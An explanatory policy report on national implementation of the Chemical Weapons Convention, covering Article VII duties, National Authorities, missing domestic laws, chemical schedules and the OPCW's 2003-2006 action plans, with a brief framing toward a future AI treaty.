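# National authorities and missing laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with lessons for an AI treaty

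## What the Convention requires each country to set up

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires countries to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 member countries, called States Parties or parties. Together they run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, a yearly meeting of all members, takes the main decisions. It elects the 41 parties on the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff. They verify the destruction of weapons, inspect chemical plants and help governments carry out the treaty, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW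 officials, for the World Trade Organization.

Article VII of the Convention requires each party to name an office, the National Authority, as its contact point, and to write the treaty's bans and controls into its own law. Nearly every party has named the office, but many have still not finished the laws. Their record is relevant to anyone drafting an artificial intelligence treaty that would require each country to set up its own monitoring body.

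### Why a treaty between states needs domestic law

In Article I of the OPCW's official text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, "each State Party" undertakes never to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. Only governments make that promise, and in most places the police cannot arrest a dye manufacturer or a shipping agent for conduct that only a treaty forbids. Yet private firms own most of the world's chemical plants, and the treaty's inspection system, as the OPCW points out in its guidance on national implementation, covers private enterprises as well as government facilities. A government therefore has to find out who makes which chemicals and in what amounts, and it has to get foreign inspectors into factories it does not own. The reasons given for India's implementing bill, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, emphasize the need for officials to collect data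 continuously, and to a timetable, from industrial units all over the country.

How much a country must legislate depends partly on its constitution. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law at once, and judges can apply it directly. In others, the United Kingdom and India among them, a treaty has no such effect until parliament passes a statute. India's act deals with this by way of a schedule, NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, which copies out the relevant articles of the treaty. (NACWC is India's National Authority.)

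Direct application still leaves a country with much to legislate, because most of Article VII consists of instructions to governments to prohibit and punish things. It contains no prison sentence, no licensing procedure and no power for an inspector to enter a building. The Uganda Gazette's *The Toxic Chemicals Prohibition and Control Act, 2016* (2016) illustrates how much a country has to add. Section 5 gives the entire Convention the force of law in Uganda, which is roughly what direct application does on the day the treaty takes effect for a country. The other 41 sections include penalties of life imprisonment for making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and up to a year in prison for failing to keep records or send reports to the National Authority. They also create licences, search warrants, powers to seize weapons and documents, and powers for inspectors to take samples and question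 staff.

*National Implementation Measures*, a summary by the London organisation VERTIC, which helps governments draft such laws, divides a good statute into penal measures, controls on chemicals, and enforcement. Some duties also apply well outside industry. For example, a bill described in a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief would require anyone who finds what they believe is a chemical weapon to notify customs or another authorised officer.

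### Article VII, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires each party to adopt, "in accordance with its constitutional processes", the measures necessary to carry out the treaty. It then sets out three specific duties. Under 1(a) a party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and must pass criminal laws to that effect. Under 1(b) it must not permit such activity in any place under its control, which is broad enough to cover land its forces hold abroad. Under 1(c) it must extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they are, so a chemist who makes nerve agent in a foreign laboratory should face prosecution at home. This last duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a party's law need not cover a company's conduct overseas, but it must cover the citizens who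 work there. Uganda went further than required and included permanent residents.

Paragraph 2 requires parties to cooperate and to give one another legal assistance in carrying out paragraph 1, for instance when a suspect is in one country and evidence such as invoices is in another. Paragraph 3 requires them to give the highest priority to keeping people safe and protecting the environment.

Under paragraph 4, each party must name an existing body as its National Authority or create a new one, and this office handles the country's contacts with the OPCW and the other parties. The party must notify the OPCW of its choice when the treaty enters into force for it. For a country that joins today, that is the 30th day after it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession, so a new member has about a month to supply a name and address.

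Paragraph 5 requires each party to tell the OPCW what legislative and administrative measures it has taken, in a report called an Article VII(5) submission. The Secretariat uses this information to write a yearly survey of national laws for the Council and the Conference. OPCW (2025) is the survey for August 2024 to July 2025. The last two paragraphs cover the parties' duty to protect confidential information and their general cooperation with the OPCW.

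Only the fourth of these seven paragraphs, which covers the National Authority, sets a date. This is odd because the treaty sets many deadlines elsewhere. Article V gives parties ten years from 1997 to destroy their weapons factories, and Article VI gives them 30 days to submit a first declaration of their chemicals and facilities. Legally, the required laws seem to need no date of their own, since a duty without a grace period binds from the first day, and a government can hardly declare its chemical industry within 30 days unless it already has the power to question it. But without a date, there is no particular day on which a party that lacks a statute becomes visibly late, while a party that lacks a National Authority is late from the day the Convention takes effect for it.

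### Scheduled chemicals and declarations

Article VI lets parties make, trade and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the treaty does not prohibit, such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. In return, each party must ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only those purposes. This duty covers every toxic chemical, but routine monitoring relies on three lists, called schedules, which sort chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much ordinary industry needs them.

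| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Often in large commercial quantities |
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Thiodiglycol (inks, dyes), DMMP (flame retardant) | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (shampoo) |
| Plant sites that a party must declare | Approved production facilities | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 30 tonnes a year |
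| Routine inspections | All declared facilities | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Trade with countries outside the treaty | Banned | Banned since April 2000 | Allowed, with a certificate of end use |

The everyday uses come from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Parties also may not hold more than one tonne each of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and the sending and receiving governments must both notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before nearly any shipment of them. The Convention also covers "discrete organic chemicals", a very broad class of carbon compounds outside the schedules. A country must declare any plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes of these a year, and the threshold drops to 30 tonnes for a plant that makes a compound containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

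After its first declaration, a party makes further declarations every year. Within 90 days of the end of each calendar year, it reports what its declarable sites did that year and how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical the whole country imported and exported, broken down by trading partner. Before each new year starts, it reports what its Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites expect to do. All of these figures come originally from the records of individual firms and laboratories.

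### What the other parties can do about a breach

Article XII contains the treaty's penalties. If a party does not fix a problem by the deadline the Council has set, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend that party's rights and privileges until it complies. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the members. It must bring especially grave cases to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. There are no fines, and Article VIII rules out expulsion. If the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

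The wording covers "any situation which contravenes the provisions" of the Convention, which includes a missing law. The best-known use of the power was over something far worse, Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons. In April 2021 the Conference adopted a decision, which the OPCW (2026) still cites in its reports to the Council, and Syria lost rights that included its vote. Syria got its vote back in July 2026, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, an Associated Press story in Hiru News. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) argues that Syria had not fully met the condition set in 2021, which was to complete every measure the Council had required.

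A party loses its vote once it owes two full years of contributions, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the party's control. There is no comparable automatic penalty for failing to pass a law, however long the delay.

### National Authorities, large and small

Parties may organise their National Authorities as they please. The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments, describes most National Authorities as committees of several ministries, usually chaired by the foreign ministry. Panama placed its authority's secretariat in the health ministry, Bolivia in the defence ministry, and Portugal in a scientific research institute. France split the work among five ministers. The template's explanatory note lists eleven functions that a party must be able to perform, with its National Authority involved to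 some degree in each. These functions include compiling data on declarable chemicals, sending declarations to the OPCW on time, licensing facilities, controlling imports and exports, escorting inspectors, protecting secrets and enforcing compliance at home.

A president or prime minister can create the office by signing the decree, but that does not give the office all its powers. The template lets the office require information from any person or company but sets no penalty for refusing. For licences and trade permits, it refers to a "Law No. [●]" on the implementation of the Convention, with the number left blank for the government to fill in.

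The United Kingdom's Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, a year before the treaty took effect. The act requires the government to report annually on its operation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes an office in the department that deals with about 350 organisations a year. Companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must by law give this office the information it requests and let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, with a few exemptions. In 2025, eleven organisations received licences for medical, pharmaceutical or research work, and two of them were permitted to produce the chemicals.

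Firms enter their figures in a secure online database, and the office turns them into the national declaration. For activities in 2024, one organisation declared Schedule 1 work, nine declared Schedule 2 work and none declared Schedule 3 production above the threshold. Another 66 made discrete organic chemicals in large amounts, down from 132 in 1997. The biggest group, 253 organisations, reported quantities too small for a site declaration. The office added these to the national totals, for which Britain sets no minimum quantity. The declaration reached The Hague on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before it was due. The OPCW made five inspections in Britain that year, and none left an unresolved issue. Three were at sites that make discrete organic chemicals, and one of these involved sampling and analysis. The other two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, where inspectors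 visited the country's one small facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and the site where Britain stores and destroys old chemical munitions.

Most of this does not exist in a country with no weapons and little or no declarable industry. According to the OPCW, the National Authority there can be one or two people inside an existing ministry who answer letters from The Hague, attend meetings, and report imports and exports of scheduled chemicals. Such a country still needs a statute. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) explains that the seven "initial measures" the OPCW adopted as its criteria in 2013 are the minimum for this kind of party. Small states do pass such laws. The Pacific law database PacLII, for example, includes an act from Kiribati with the full English text of the treaty attached. The *Framework* also advises governments to consider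 the toxic chemicals that pass through their territory as well as those that stay, and a country with no chemical plants may still have a busy port.

### A shipment through a country with an office and no law

Suppose a trader sells five tonnes of thiodiglycol to a dye works overseas. Thiodiglycol is a common ingredient of inks and dyes, but it is on Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The exporting and importing countries are both parties to the Convention and have working laws. The drums spend two weeks waiting for a second ship at a port in a third country, which is also a party. That country has a National Authority of two people in its foreign ministry, but it has no decree giving them powers and no implementing legislation.

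Before the ship arrives, the office will probably not know about the cargo. Under the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008), which are voluntary, the exporting country names the final destination and leaves out any country the goods merely pass through, even if they wait there in storage for another ship. If the office does learn of the cargo, it can write to its counterpart in the exporting country and ask about the buyer. Paragraph 4 created the office for this kind of liaison, which needs no statute.

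While the drums are in port, the office can telephone the shipping agent and ask for the papers, but no law obliges the agent to provide them. The office can also ask customs for help. Customs officers may have powers of their own if, say, the cargo manifest is false, but they have little basis to act if it is accurate. The OPCW's template suggests a remedy from Singapore's legislation, under which officials can demand documents from anyone who handles a scheduled chemical in transit and can hold the ship in port until they get them.

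If a buyer in a country outside the Convention offers a better price, the trader may book the drums onto a ship going there instead. The treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with such countries, so the transit country is arguably in breach if it lets the drums leave. Its office can warn the OPCW, the exporting country and its own minister. It cannot refuse an export licence, since nobody needs one, and it has no power to impound the drums. Prosecutors there cannot charge the trader with breaking the ban, because their parliament never enacted it. The exporting country may be able to prosecute if the trader is its citizen and its law applies to nationals abroad, as paragraph 1(c) requires.

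The exporting country will declare five tonnes sent, and the destination country will declare nothing received. The Secretariat compares such figures, and for thiodiglycol it treats any difference above one tonne as a discrepancy. It then writes to both governments, but the transit country may never hear of it. Because trade figures are not due until 90 days after the end of the year, a diversion in January could take almost fifteen months to show up.

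Suppose the drums never leave the country because the trader sells them to a workshop near the port. They now count as an import. If the exporting country learns of the sale and declares it, the Secretariat sends its letter to the two people in the foreign ministry, who have to fill in a reply form. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists possible explanations, including that a country counts only shipments above certain weights. In this case, the figures differ because nobody had to tell the office anything. The office can ask the workshop what it bought and what it did with it, and pass on whatever the owner chooses to say. Rautenbach and Kumar list reasons why import and export figures fail to match, and the first is the lack of effective national legislation to collect the data.

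## 1997 to 2003: most parties report no complete law

### The 1993 manual

Governments had help with drafting laws long before the Convention took effect. In December 1993, every national delegation to the Preparatory Commission, which was setting up the OPCW, received a *Manual for National Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. *Measures to Implement the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 1999), by two Americans who worked on the manual, traces it to a fear that countries would implement the treaty inconsistently. The treaty was hard to fit into national law, and each country might do so without regard to the others. A firm might then have to report a chemical in one country but not in another.

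Jurists, diplomats, officials and members of parliament from every region reviewed the text. It set out the treaty's obligations and suggested ways of meeting them, partly to reassure governments that the legal problems were finite. A new edition in February 1998 added a prototype statute of 22 sections and references to laws that countries had already passed. The statute covered the National Authority, trade in scheduled chemicals, company reports, inspections, search warrants, confidentiality and legal cooperation with other countries.

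Drafters could also compare what other governments had chosen. Germany punished firms that negligently failed to report, while Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom punished only intentional or reckless failures. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) note in *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* that German law also let people refuse to give answers that would incriminate them. They advised countries with no chemical industry to legislate as if they might acquire one, because firms prefer to build where they know the rules.

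The manual went online for free in late 1999. Tanzman and Kellman recommended a Pentium computer with 32 megabytes of memory and a fast connection, which not every justice ministry had. Still, a country that wanted a law could get a template and examples of foreign laws to copy from.

### How the gap came to light

The OPCW learned about national laws mainly from parties' submissions under Article VII(5), which came in slowly. According to the OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003), no party had made a submission when the Conference first met in May 1997, and 40 of 120 had done so by November 1998. Over the next two and a half years, only 13 more parties reported while 23 more countries joined the Convention, so the number of parties that had not reported rose from 80 to 90.

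In November 1998 the OPCW compiled extracts from the laws it had received. Some countries had passed a single act, some had amended several existing laws, and some had adopted the whole text of the treaty. The extracts did not cover countries that had sent nothing. A few of those countries might already have had adequate laws. The OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) points out that the existing penal code and customs rules may be enough where a treaty applies directly.

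In June 2000, on a mandate from the Conference, the Secretariat sent every party a questionnaire about its controls on scheduled chemicals. By mid-March 2001 it had 52 replies, 13 of them from parties that had never reported before. In the preliminary analysis, the OPCW's *Legislation Questionnaire* (2001), 92% of those who replied had some legislation. But governments with a law to describe were probably more likely to answer, and only 38% of all parties had reported any measures by then.

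Even these laws had large gaps. Only 29% of the parties with legislation applied it to their citizens abroad, which Article VII expressly requires. About 36% had not banned transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals to and from countries outside the treaty, although the treaty's ban had taken effect the previous April, and 13% had not banned such transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. One in ten had no penalties for breaking the rules on scheduled chemicals. Of the parties with legislation, 40% were redrafting their laws or adding to them.

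Some governments replied that they were complying fully in practice, because they gave licences only for permitted purposes. The Secretariat answered that preventing violations is not the same as prosecuting violators. A licensing office can turn down a suspicious applicant, but it can do little about a trader who never applies unless the law makes trading without a licence a crime.

National laws were also inconsistent, as people had feared in 1993. Many scheduled chemicals are sold in mixtures, and parties had set very different concentrations below which firms could ignore a mixture. For Schedule 2 chemicals these limits ranged from 1% to 30%, so firms could ignore a drum containing 20% of such a chemical in some countries but not in others. The Secretariat concluded that parties could not apply the Convention uniformly while their laws differed so widely, and suggested that they might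 agree on a basic model law.

Officials also struggled to find the chemicals and the firms. Industry databases were out of date, and national associations did not include every company. About 72% of the problems parties reported involved customs. Five parties complained that the standard international customs codes were inadequate for tracking scheduled chemicals, and one pointed out that a single mixture might have ten trade names. Two parties with free trade zones said that their obligations for goods in transit were unclear, so the example of the port with the drums of thiodiglycol is realistic. The reasons parties gave for late laws ranged from crowded legislative timetables to the lack of a parliament.

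In December 2001, in response to the attacks of 11 September, the Council gave the laws required by Article VII a priority role in the OPCW's contribution to the fight against terrorism. In June 2002 the Secretariat used the OPCW's *Legislation Questionnaire* (2002) to ask governments whether they could prosecute people and companies for each of the acts that Article I forbids, whether their laws covered toxic chemicals outside the schedules, and whether they could punish a firm for failing to report. The Secretariat also wanted to know about cooperation between countries, because authorities are unlikely to be able to help another country investigate an act that is not a crime in their own.

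These answers let the Secretariat count complete laws for the first time. In October 2002 it found 39 among 145 parties. By February 2003 there were 42, according to *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003). Of the 86 parties that had answered the questionnaire by then, 11 had no legislation to enforce any of the duties in Article I. Sims, a specialist in disarmament treaties at the London School of Economics, called the situation "unacceptable".

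### The United States was late too

The United States had led much of the treaty's negotiation and had one of the world's largest chemical industries. It ratified the Convention in April 1997, a few days before it took effect, but had no implementing act. The Senate passed a bill that May. Congress then attached it to sanctions on foreign suppliers of Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. The act became law in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. The Commerce Department published the reporting rules for companies at the end of December 1999, and the American industry declarations reached The Hague in the spring of 2000, almost three years late.

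Lack of money or legal skill can hardly explain this. Part of the trouble was the quarrel over Iran, which had nothing to do with chemical plants. The bill also raised awkward questions about how far foreign inspectors could go on private property. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which works for the US Congress, reports that the bill contained protections for confidential business information, limits on inspectors' access, and procedures for search warrants.

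The treaty's American supporters wanted the bill to pass, but two of its provisions worried them. One let the president block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that any party can request to any site in another party's territory. The other barred the OPCW from taking chemical samples out of the country for analysis. Both provisions were meant to protect national security and trade secrets, and both became law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), supporters had objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the Convention, and that the treaty would suffer if other countries copied the idea.

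The delay affected other parties. The Secretariat carries out routine industrial inspections only at sites that governments have declared, so until 2000 it inspected plants in other countries but not those of their American competitors. It also had no American industry figures to compare with the trade other countries reported with the United States.

India took longer still to bring a law into force, even though it had declared a stockpile of chemical weapons. It set up its National Authority in 1997 and passed an act in 2000, but the act took effect only on 1 July 2005, according to NACWC.

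### The First Review Conference

The Convention requires its members to review how it is working after about five years, and again after ten. The First Review Conference met in The Hague from 28 April to 9 May 2003, with 110 of the 151 parties present. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist writing from a drafter's perspective, blames poor preparations on a financial crisis in 2001, the replacement of the OPCW's first Director-General in 2002, and the new work on terrorism. Delegates did not start discussing substantive issues until after October 2002.

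At the start of the First Review Conference, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling chemical weapons. Iran denied it and replied, among other things, that American national legislation was contrary to the Convention (Kelle 2003, *The CWC After Its First Review Conference*). On the last day, a small group from the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Iran settled the disputed passages of the final report, and the conference finished shortly before midnight.

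In that report, published by the OPCW, the delegates called national implementation "one of the essential conditions for the functioning of the Convention". They noted that 115 parties had named a National Authority and that the situation of the rest needed urgent attention. They called the number of parties that had not reported their laws a major concern, and said that even more lacked laws covering all the essential areas. Such countries might be unable to enforce the treaty's bans or help other countries' prosecutors. They added that terrorism had made the laws more urgent, but that the duty to pass them came from the Convention itself.

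The Council had reminded parties of Article VII as recently as March 2002, but reminders had not been enough. The new Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter, proposed an action plan with more active and better targeted support. The delegates agreed that the Conference should develop one at its next regular session, in October 2003. They also told the Council to monitor progress closely and, "at an appropriate time", to recommend measures to ensure compliance. They did not specify the time or the measures.

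Kelle, who followed the conference for the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, called the record on laws and declarations "dismal". He saw a tendency to gloss over past failures, and some delegations worked to remove passages that would have shown which countries had fallen short. Yet he judged the glass "definitely half-full". More than 50 of the report's 134 paragraphs gave somebody a task, though many tasks had no date. Mathews noted that some parties with laws had covered particular obligations, such as those on the listed chemicals, but neglected the general ban on using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

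The conference had also called on parties to report on their laws, problems and needs before October. On 1 July the Secretariat wrote to 97 of them, offering help and asking, among other things, whether they wanted it. It followed up by fax, email and telephone through July and August, and met 67 delegations. By the cut-off date in September it had received 33 replies, and roughly two-thirds of the governments had not answered. Some replies reported progress, such as the approval of a bill by Algeria's lower house in June.

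### Where things stood in 2003

The OPCW later measured progress against these figures for 2003, which appear in the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Twelfth Session* (2007):

| Indicator | Parties, out of 154 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Authority established | 126 | 82% |
| Article VII(5) submission received | 94 | 61% |
| Comprehensive legislation | 51 | 33% |
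| Penalty for failure to declare | 61 | 40% |

So at least 75 parties had an office but no complete law. The count covers National Authorities that governments had reported to the OPCW, and some of these were purely interim. According to the OPCW, countries commonly begin by naming a provisional authority, which acts as a contact point and starts work on the legislation. The office gets its legal powers, and the money and staff to use them, only when the law passes.

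An Article VII(5) submission could be the full text of a statute, a summary, or answers to the 2002 questionnaire. Dominica counted as having made one, although it had told the OPCW that it had no legislation codifying the Convention and believed it could instead prosecute offenders under its Biological Weapons Act and Extradition Act. Counting submissions could also miss a country that had an adequate law but had never reported it. Submissions rose quickly once the Secretariat began sending questionnaires, from 53 in May 2001 to more than 90 in September 2003, and some of that increase may reflect better reporting rather than new legislation.

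Comprehensive legislation was a much stiffer test. A party had to have all of the following:

- the bans in Article I, with penalties for breaking them
- application of the law to its citizens abroad
- the treaty's full definition of chemical weapons, which covers toxic chemicals outside the schedules
- penalties for breaking the rules on chemicals in each of the three schedules
- enforcement of end-use certificates for exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the treaty
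- penalties for failing to report declarable activities

A country that met five of these counted the same as a country that met none. The other 103 parties were therefore a mixed group, and some may not have reported all the laws they had. Counted separately, 92 parties had enacted the Article I bans, 86 had penalties for violating them, and 73 applied their law to citizens abroad.

The test could also be too generous. The Secretariat relied on governments' answers to its questionnaires and on its own reading of the laws they sent, and neither showed whether anyone enforced those laws. It also wasn't always clear whom a law covered. Sims explains that Parliament included a clause binding public servants in Britain's act after campaigners insisted that nobody should be able to use government service as an excuse. Even in 2007, only five parties had explicitly confirmed to the OPCW that their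 legislation covered soldiers and police. The Secretariat assumed that the other parties' legislation covered them too, or that the treaty bound them directly.

The penalty for failing to declare matters most for the treaty's monitoring, because declarations depend on what firms disclose. The OPCW had no report of such a penalty for 93 countries. A reported penalty, or the lack of one, does not show whether a country's declarations were complete or whether it sent them at all. A government may collect good data from cooperative firms without penalties, and one with strict penalties may still file late. By the deadline of 31 March 2001, fewer than a quarter of the parties had declared their activities for the previous year, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

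## 2003 to 2009: the plan of action and its missed deadline

On 24 October 2003, six and a half years after the Convention took effect, the Conference set November 2005, the month of its tenth regular session, as the target for parties to finish their laws. The four-page decision, the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), covers each party's problems, the resources for solving them, the timetable and oversight.

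### What the plan required

The Conference first told the Secretariat to work out what was holding parties back and to report to the Council in March 2004. It asked governments that wanted help, and those that could give it, to come forward by 1 March if possible.

The Secretariat was to offer "sustained technical support" to any party that asked for help in setting up an office, passing a law or writing administrative rules. It had to fund this from its ordinary budget and voluntary donations from governments. There was little new money. The US State Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2003), a cable from the American delegation reporting on the session, says the Conference adopted a budget of about €73 million for 2004, with an extra €250,000 for cooperation and assistance of all kinds. The Conference also encouraged parties to advise one another on drafting, and specified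 that the laws should cover any toxic chemical.

Under the timetable, each party set its own "realistic target dates", no later than November 2005, for naming a National Authority, passing the law, and sending the full text to The Hague. The National Authority was to be named as soon as possible. Instead of sending the full text, a country where treaties apply directly could describe the specific measures it had taken. The Conference added that the November 2005 date was "without prejudice to the timelines set by the Convention", so it did not excuse earlier delays.

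The Secretariat would report to every second session of the Council. The Conference would review progress in 2004 and again at the deadline, when it would "consider and decide on any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary" to ensure that all parties complied with Article VII.

### The bargain over Article XII

The phrase "appropriate measures" was a compromise. By the American delegation's account, India and Iran threatened at the start of the session to block consensus on the plan. Eric Javits, the American ambassador, and the Spanish diplomat chairing the talks met both delegations. The Americans wanted the text to call it "imperative" that parties meet the 2005 date, and to provide for a decision on measures if they did not. India and Iran accepted both points once the text made no direct or indirect reference to Article XII, under which the Conference can suspend a party's rights.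 The American delegation reasoned that the Conference could still choose further help, more time or punishment when it made that decision.

This is only the American side's account, from a cable that opens with the statement that the United States had achieved all its main objectives. Still, India and Iran seem to have objected more to penalties than to laws. During the same session, Iran asked for the OPCW's records to be corrected to show that Iranian legislation covered all the key areas. A year later, the American delegation reported in the US State Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004) that both countries had spoken in the Council in favour of the work on Article VII. India was disappointed with the progress and asked how the Conference planned to conduct its 2005 review. India's own act took effect only four months before that review.

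### November 2005

In the plan's first year, between October 2003 and November 2004, the number of parties with comprehensive legislation rose only from 51 to 52, while 12 more countries joined the Convention. In the OPCW's *Further Action Under the Plan of Action* (2004), the Conference urged parties that had not reported on their efforts to do so without delay. It also told the Secretariat to list, before each Council session, which parties had asked for help, which had offered it and what the results were.

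Governments moved faster in 2005, but most still missed the deadline. By 17 October, 147 of 174 parties had named a National Authority and 59 had comprehensive legislation, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). Those 59 made up 34% of the membership, compared with 33% two years earlier. Twenty of the 174 had joined since the plan began, so they had less time. But even if all 59 parties with comprehensive legislation were older members, at least 95 of the 154 countries that were parties in October 2003 still lacked it.

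Forty-seven of the parties without a law had prepared a draft. The Secretariat had by then written or commented on 152 drafts, compared with 36 two years before, although some were successive versions of the same bill. It estimated that about 150 parties had made some progress with legislation, up from about 100. But 27 parties had no National Authority, and some had given no explanation. Some of the 59 parties with complete laws still needed detailed regulations before officials could enforce the laws.

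### The argument over penalties

Governments had been arguing since the summer about what to do with the latecomers. On 30 June 2005 the American delegation circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial document for discussion. Ralf Trapp, Lisa Tabassi and Santiago Oñate, the OPCW's legal adviser, described the non-paper and the debate that followed it in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2005). They reported the arguments but did not say which governments made them.

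The Americans proposed a test of minimum political commitment. A party would fail if it lacked a National Authority, a bill before parliament, or draft rules for the treaty's industrial controls. A party that failed could not stand for election to the Council or hold any office in the Conference until it met its obligations, and the OPCW would help it only with Article VII. Parties with drafts or incomplete laws would get six more months if they submitted a plan and reported on it after 90 and 180 days. After that, they would face the same penalties. At the end of 2006, the Conference would take any necessary measures under Article XII and might also have the Director-General send the UN Security Council a list of the parties still in default.

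A significant number of delegations wanted some consequence for missing the deadline, because the Conference would lose credibility if it just let the deadline slip. Others thought that most of the delays had valid reasons and that more help would achieve more than penalties. Some asked why countries should be penalized for passing laws late when countries that were late in destroying their weapons were not. Other delegations answered that the Convention has its own provisions for delays in destruction. The comparison was awkward for the United States, because the session that adopted the plan had also given it until the end of 2007 to destroy 45% of its stockpile and had agreed in principle to extend its final deadline. Russia got similar extensions.

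The proposed penalties also had a legal weakness. Eligibility for the Council and participation in cooperation programmes are rights under the treaty, and delegations pointed out that the Conference could not suspend them unless the Council acted first. Governments disagreed about whether Article XII was meant for cases like this. Some claimed that only a breach of the core bans in Article I could be referred to the United Nations. Others replied that the negotiators had deliberately left such a limit out of Article XII, and that a missing law could well threaten international peace when terrorists might seek chemical weapons. The broader reading fits the wording of Article XII better, but several governments doubted that a country without the means to write a statute had committed a material breach.

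Another, more practical worry was that penalties might put off countries that had not yet joined. Some governments would never agree to a punitive decision, so the Conference would have had to vote on one, and delegates expected a vote to cause serious divisions.

When the session opened on 7 November, Javits (2005), in *10 Conference Of States Parties to the OPCW*, told delegates that the plan had been an implicit two-year grace period for "widespread noncompliance with fundamental treaty obligations". He said that it had not fully succeeded and that countries that had still not complied needed a "louder alarm clock". He warned that if the Conference agreed on nothing, parties would have to consider other ways of ensuring compliance.

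### The decision of 2005

Delegates reached consensus at the last moment. The OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), which the Conference adopted on 11 November, acknowledged "the success of the plan of action" and set new dates.

| | American proposal, June 2005 | Conference decision, November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties without a National Authority | Immediate penalties, except for new members | Name one by the Council session of May 2006 |
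| Parties without complete laws | Six months' grace if they have drafts or partial laws | Report steps by November 2006, and plan to finish by December 2006 |
| Right to hold office | None until the party meets its obligations | No change |
| Help from the OPCW | Only for Article VII | Authorities and laws first, for parties that have no authority and have sent no information |
| If the new dates pass | Measures under Article XII, and possibly a list for the Security Council | Council consults the party and asks it to redress the situation; Conference considers "appropriate measures" |

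A party could meet the November 2006 deadline without passing a law, by giving notice that a bill had reached the justice ministry, for example. In a separate paragraph, the Conference urged each late party to draw up a national plan, preferably by the end of 2005, for fulfilling its obligations by the Conference's December 2006 session.

The paragraph on assistance came closest to a sanction. It resembles the American idea of cutting off other help, but it refers only to priorities. It also opens by protecting the parties' rights under Article X, on defence against chemical attack, and Article XI, on economic and technical cooperation. A party could avoid this mild restriction by submitting some information. The Conference also had the Secretariat publish the contact details of every National Authority on the OPCW's website, where a missing office would be obvious.

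For parties that stayed silent, the decision borrows from Article VIII, under which the Council takes up doubts about compliance. The Council was to consult such a party and request it "to take measures to redress the situation". Article VIII requires the party to do so within a specified time, but the Conference left that out. The omission matters because the Conference can suspend a party's rights under Article XII only after the party misses the Council's deadline. Oñate, Trapp and Tabassi, in the Harvard Sussex Program bulletin, note that the decision refers to both articles "only euphemistically". The preamble also alludes only indirectly to the Security Council, mentioning unnamed UN resolutions on disarmament treaties straight after affirming the OPCW's independence.

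### The follow-up decisions, 2006 to 2009

The new dates had some effect. Between the two Conferences, the number of parties without a National Authority fell from 27 to 9, according to the OPCW's *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Eleventh Session* (2006). Three of the nine, the Comoros, Montenegro and the Central African Republic, had only just joined. Mauritania, a party since 1998, had only formed a committee of ministries to set up its authority. Timor-Leste had cancelled a training trip because of a political and military crisis. Cambodia's king had issued a decree in July 2006 creating an authority for chemical, nuclear, biological and radioactive weapons, but the OPCW still counted Cambodia among the countries without one in August 2007.

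By November 2006, 69 parties had still reported no law. Of these, 62 had told the OPCW what steps they were taking, which was all the Conference had asked of them by that date. Senior Secretariat officials had also approached the ambassadors of 22 parties to discuss their prospects and needs. The OPCW's *Sustaining Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2006), which the Conference adopted that December, extended the 2005 decision for a year and asked the Secretariat to specify what stage each late party's legislation had reached.

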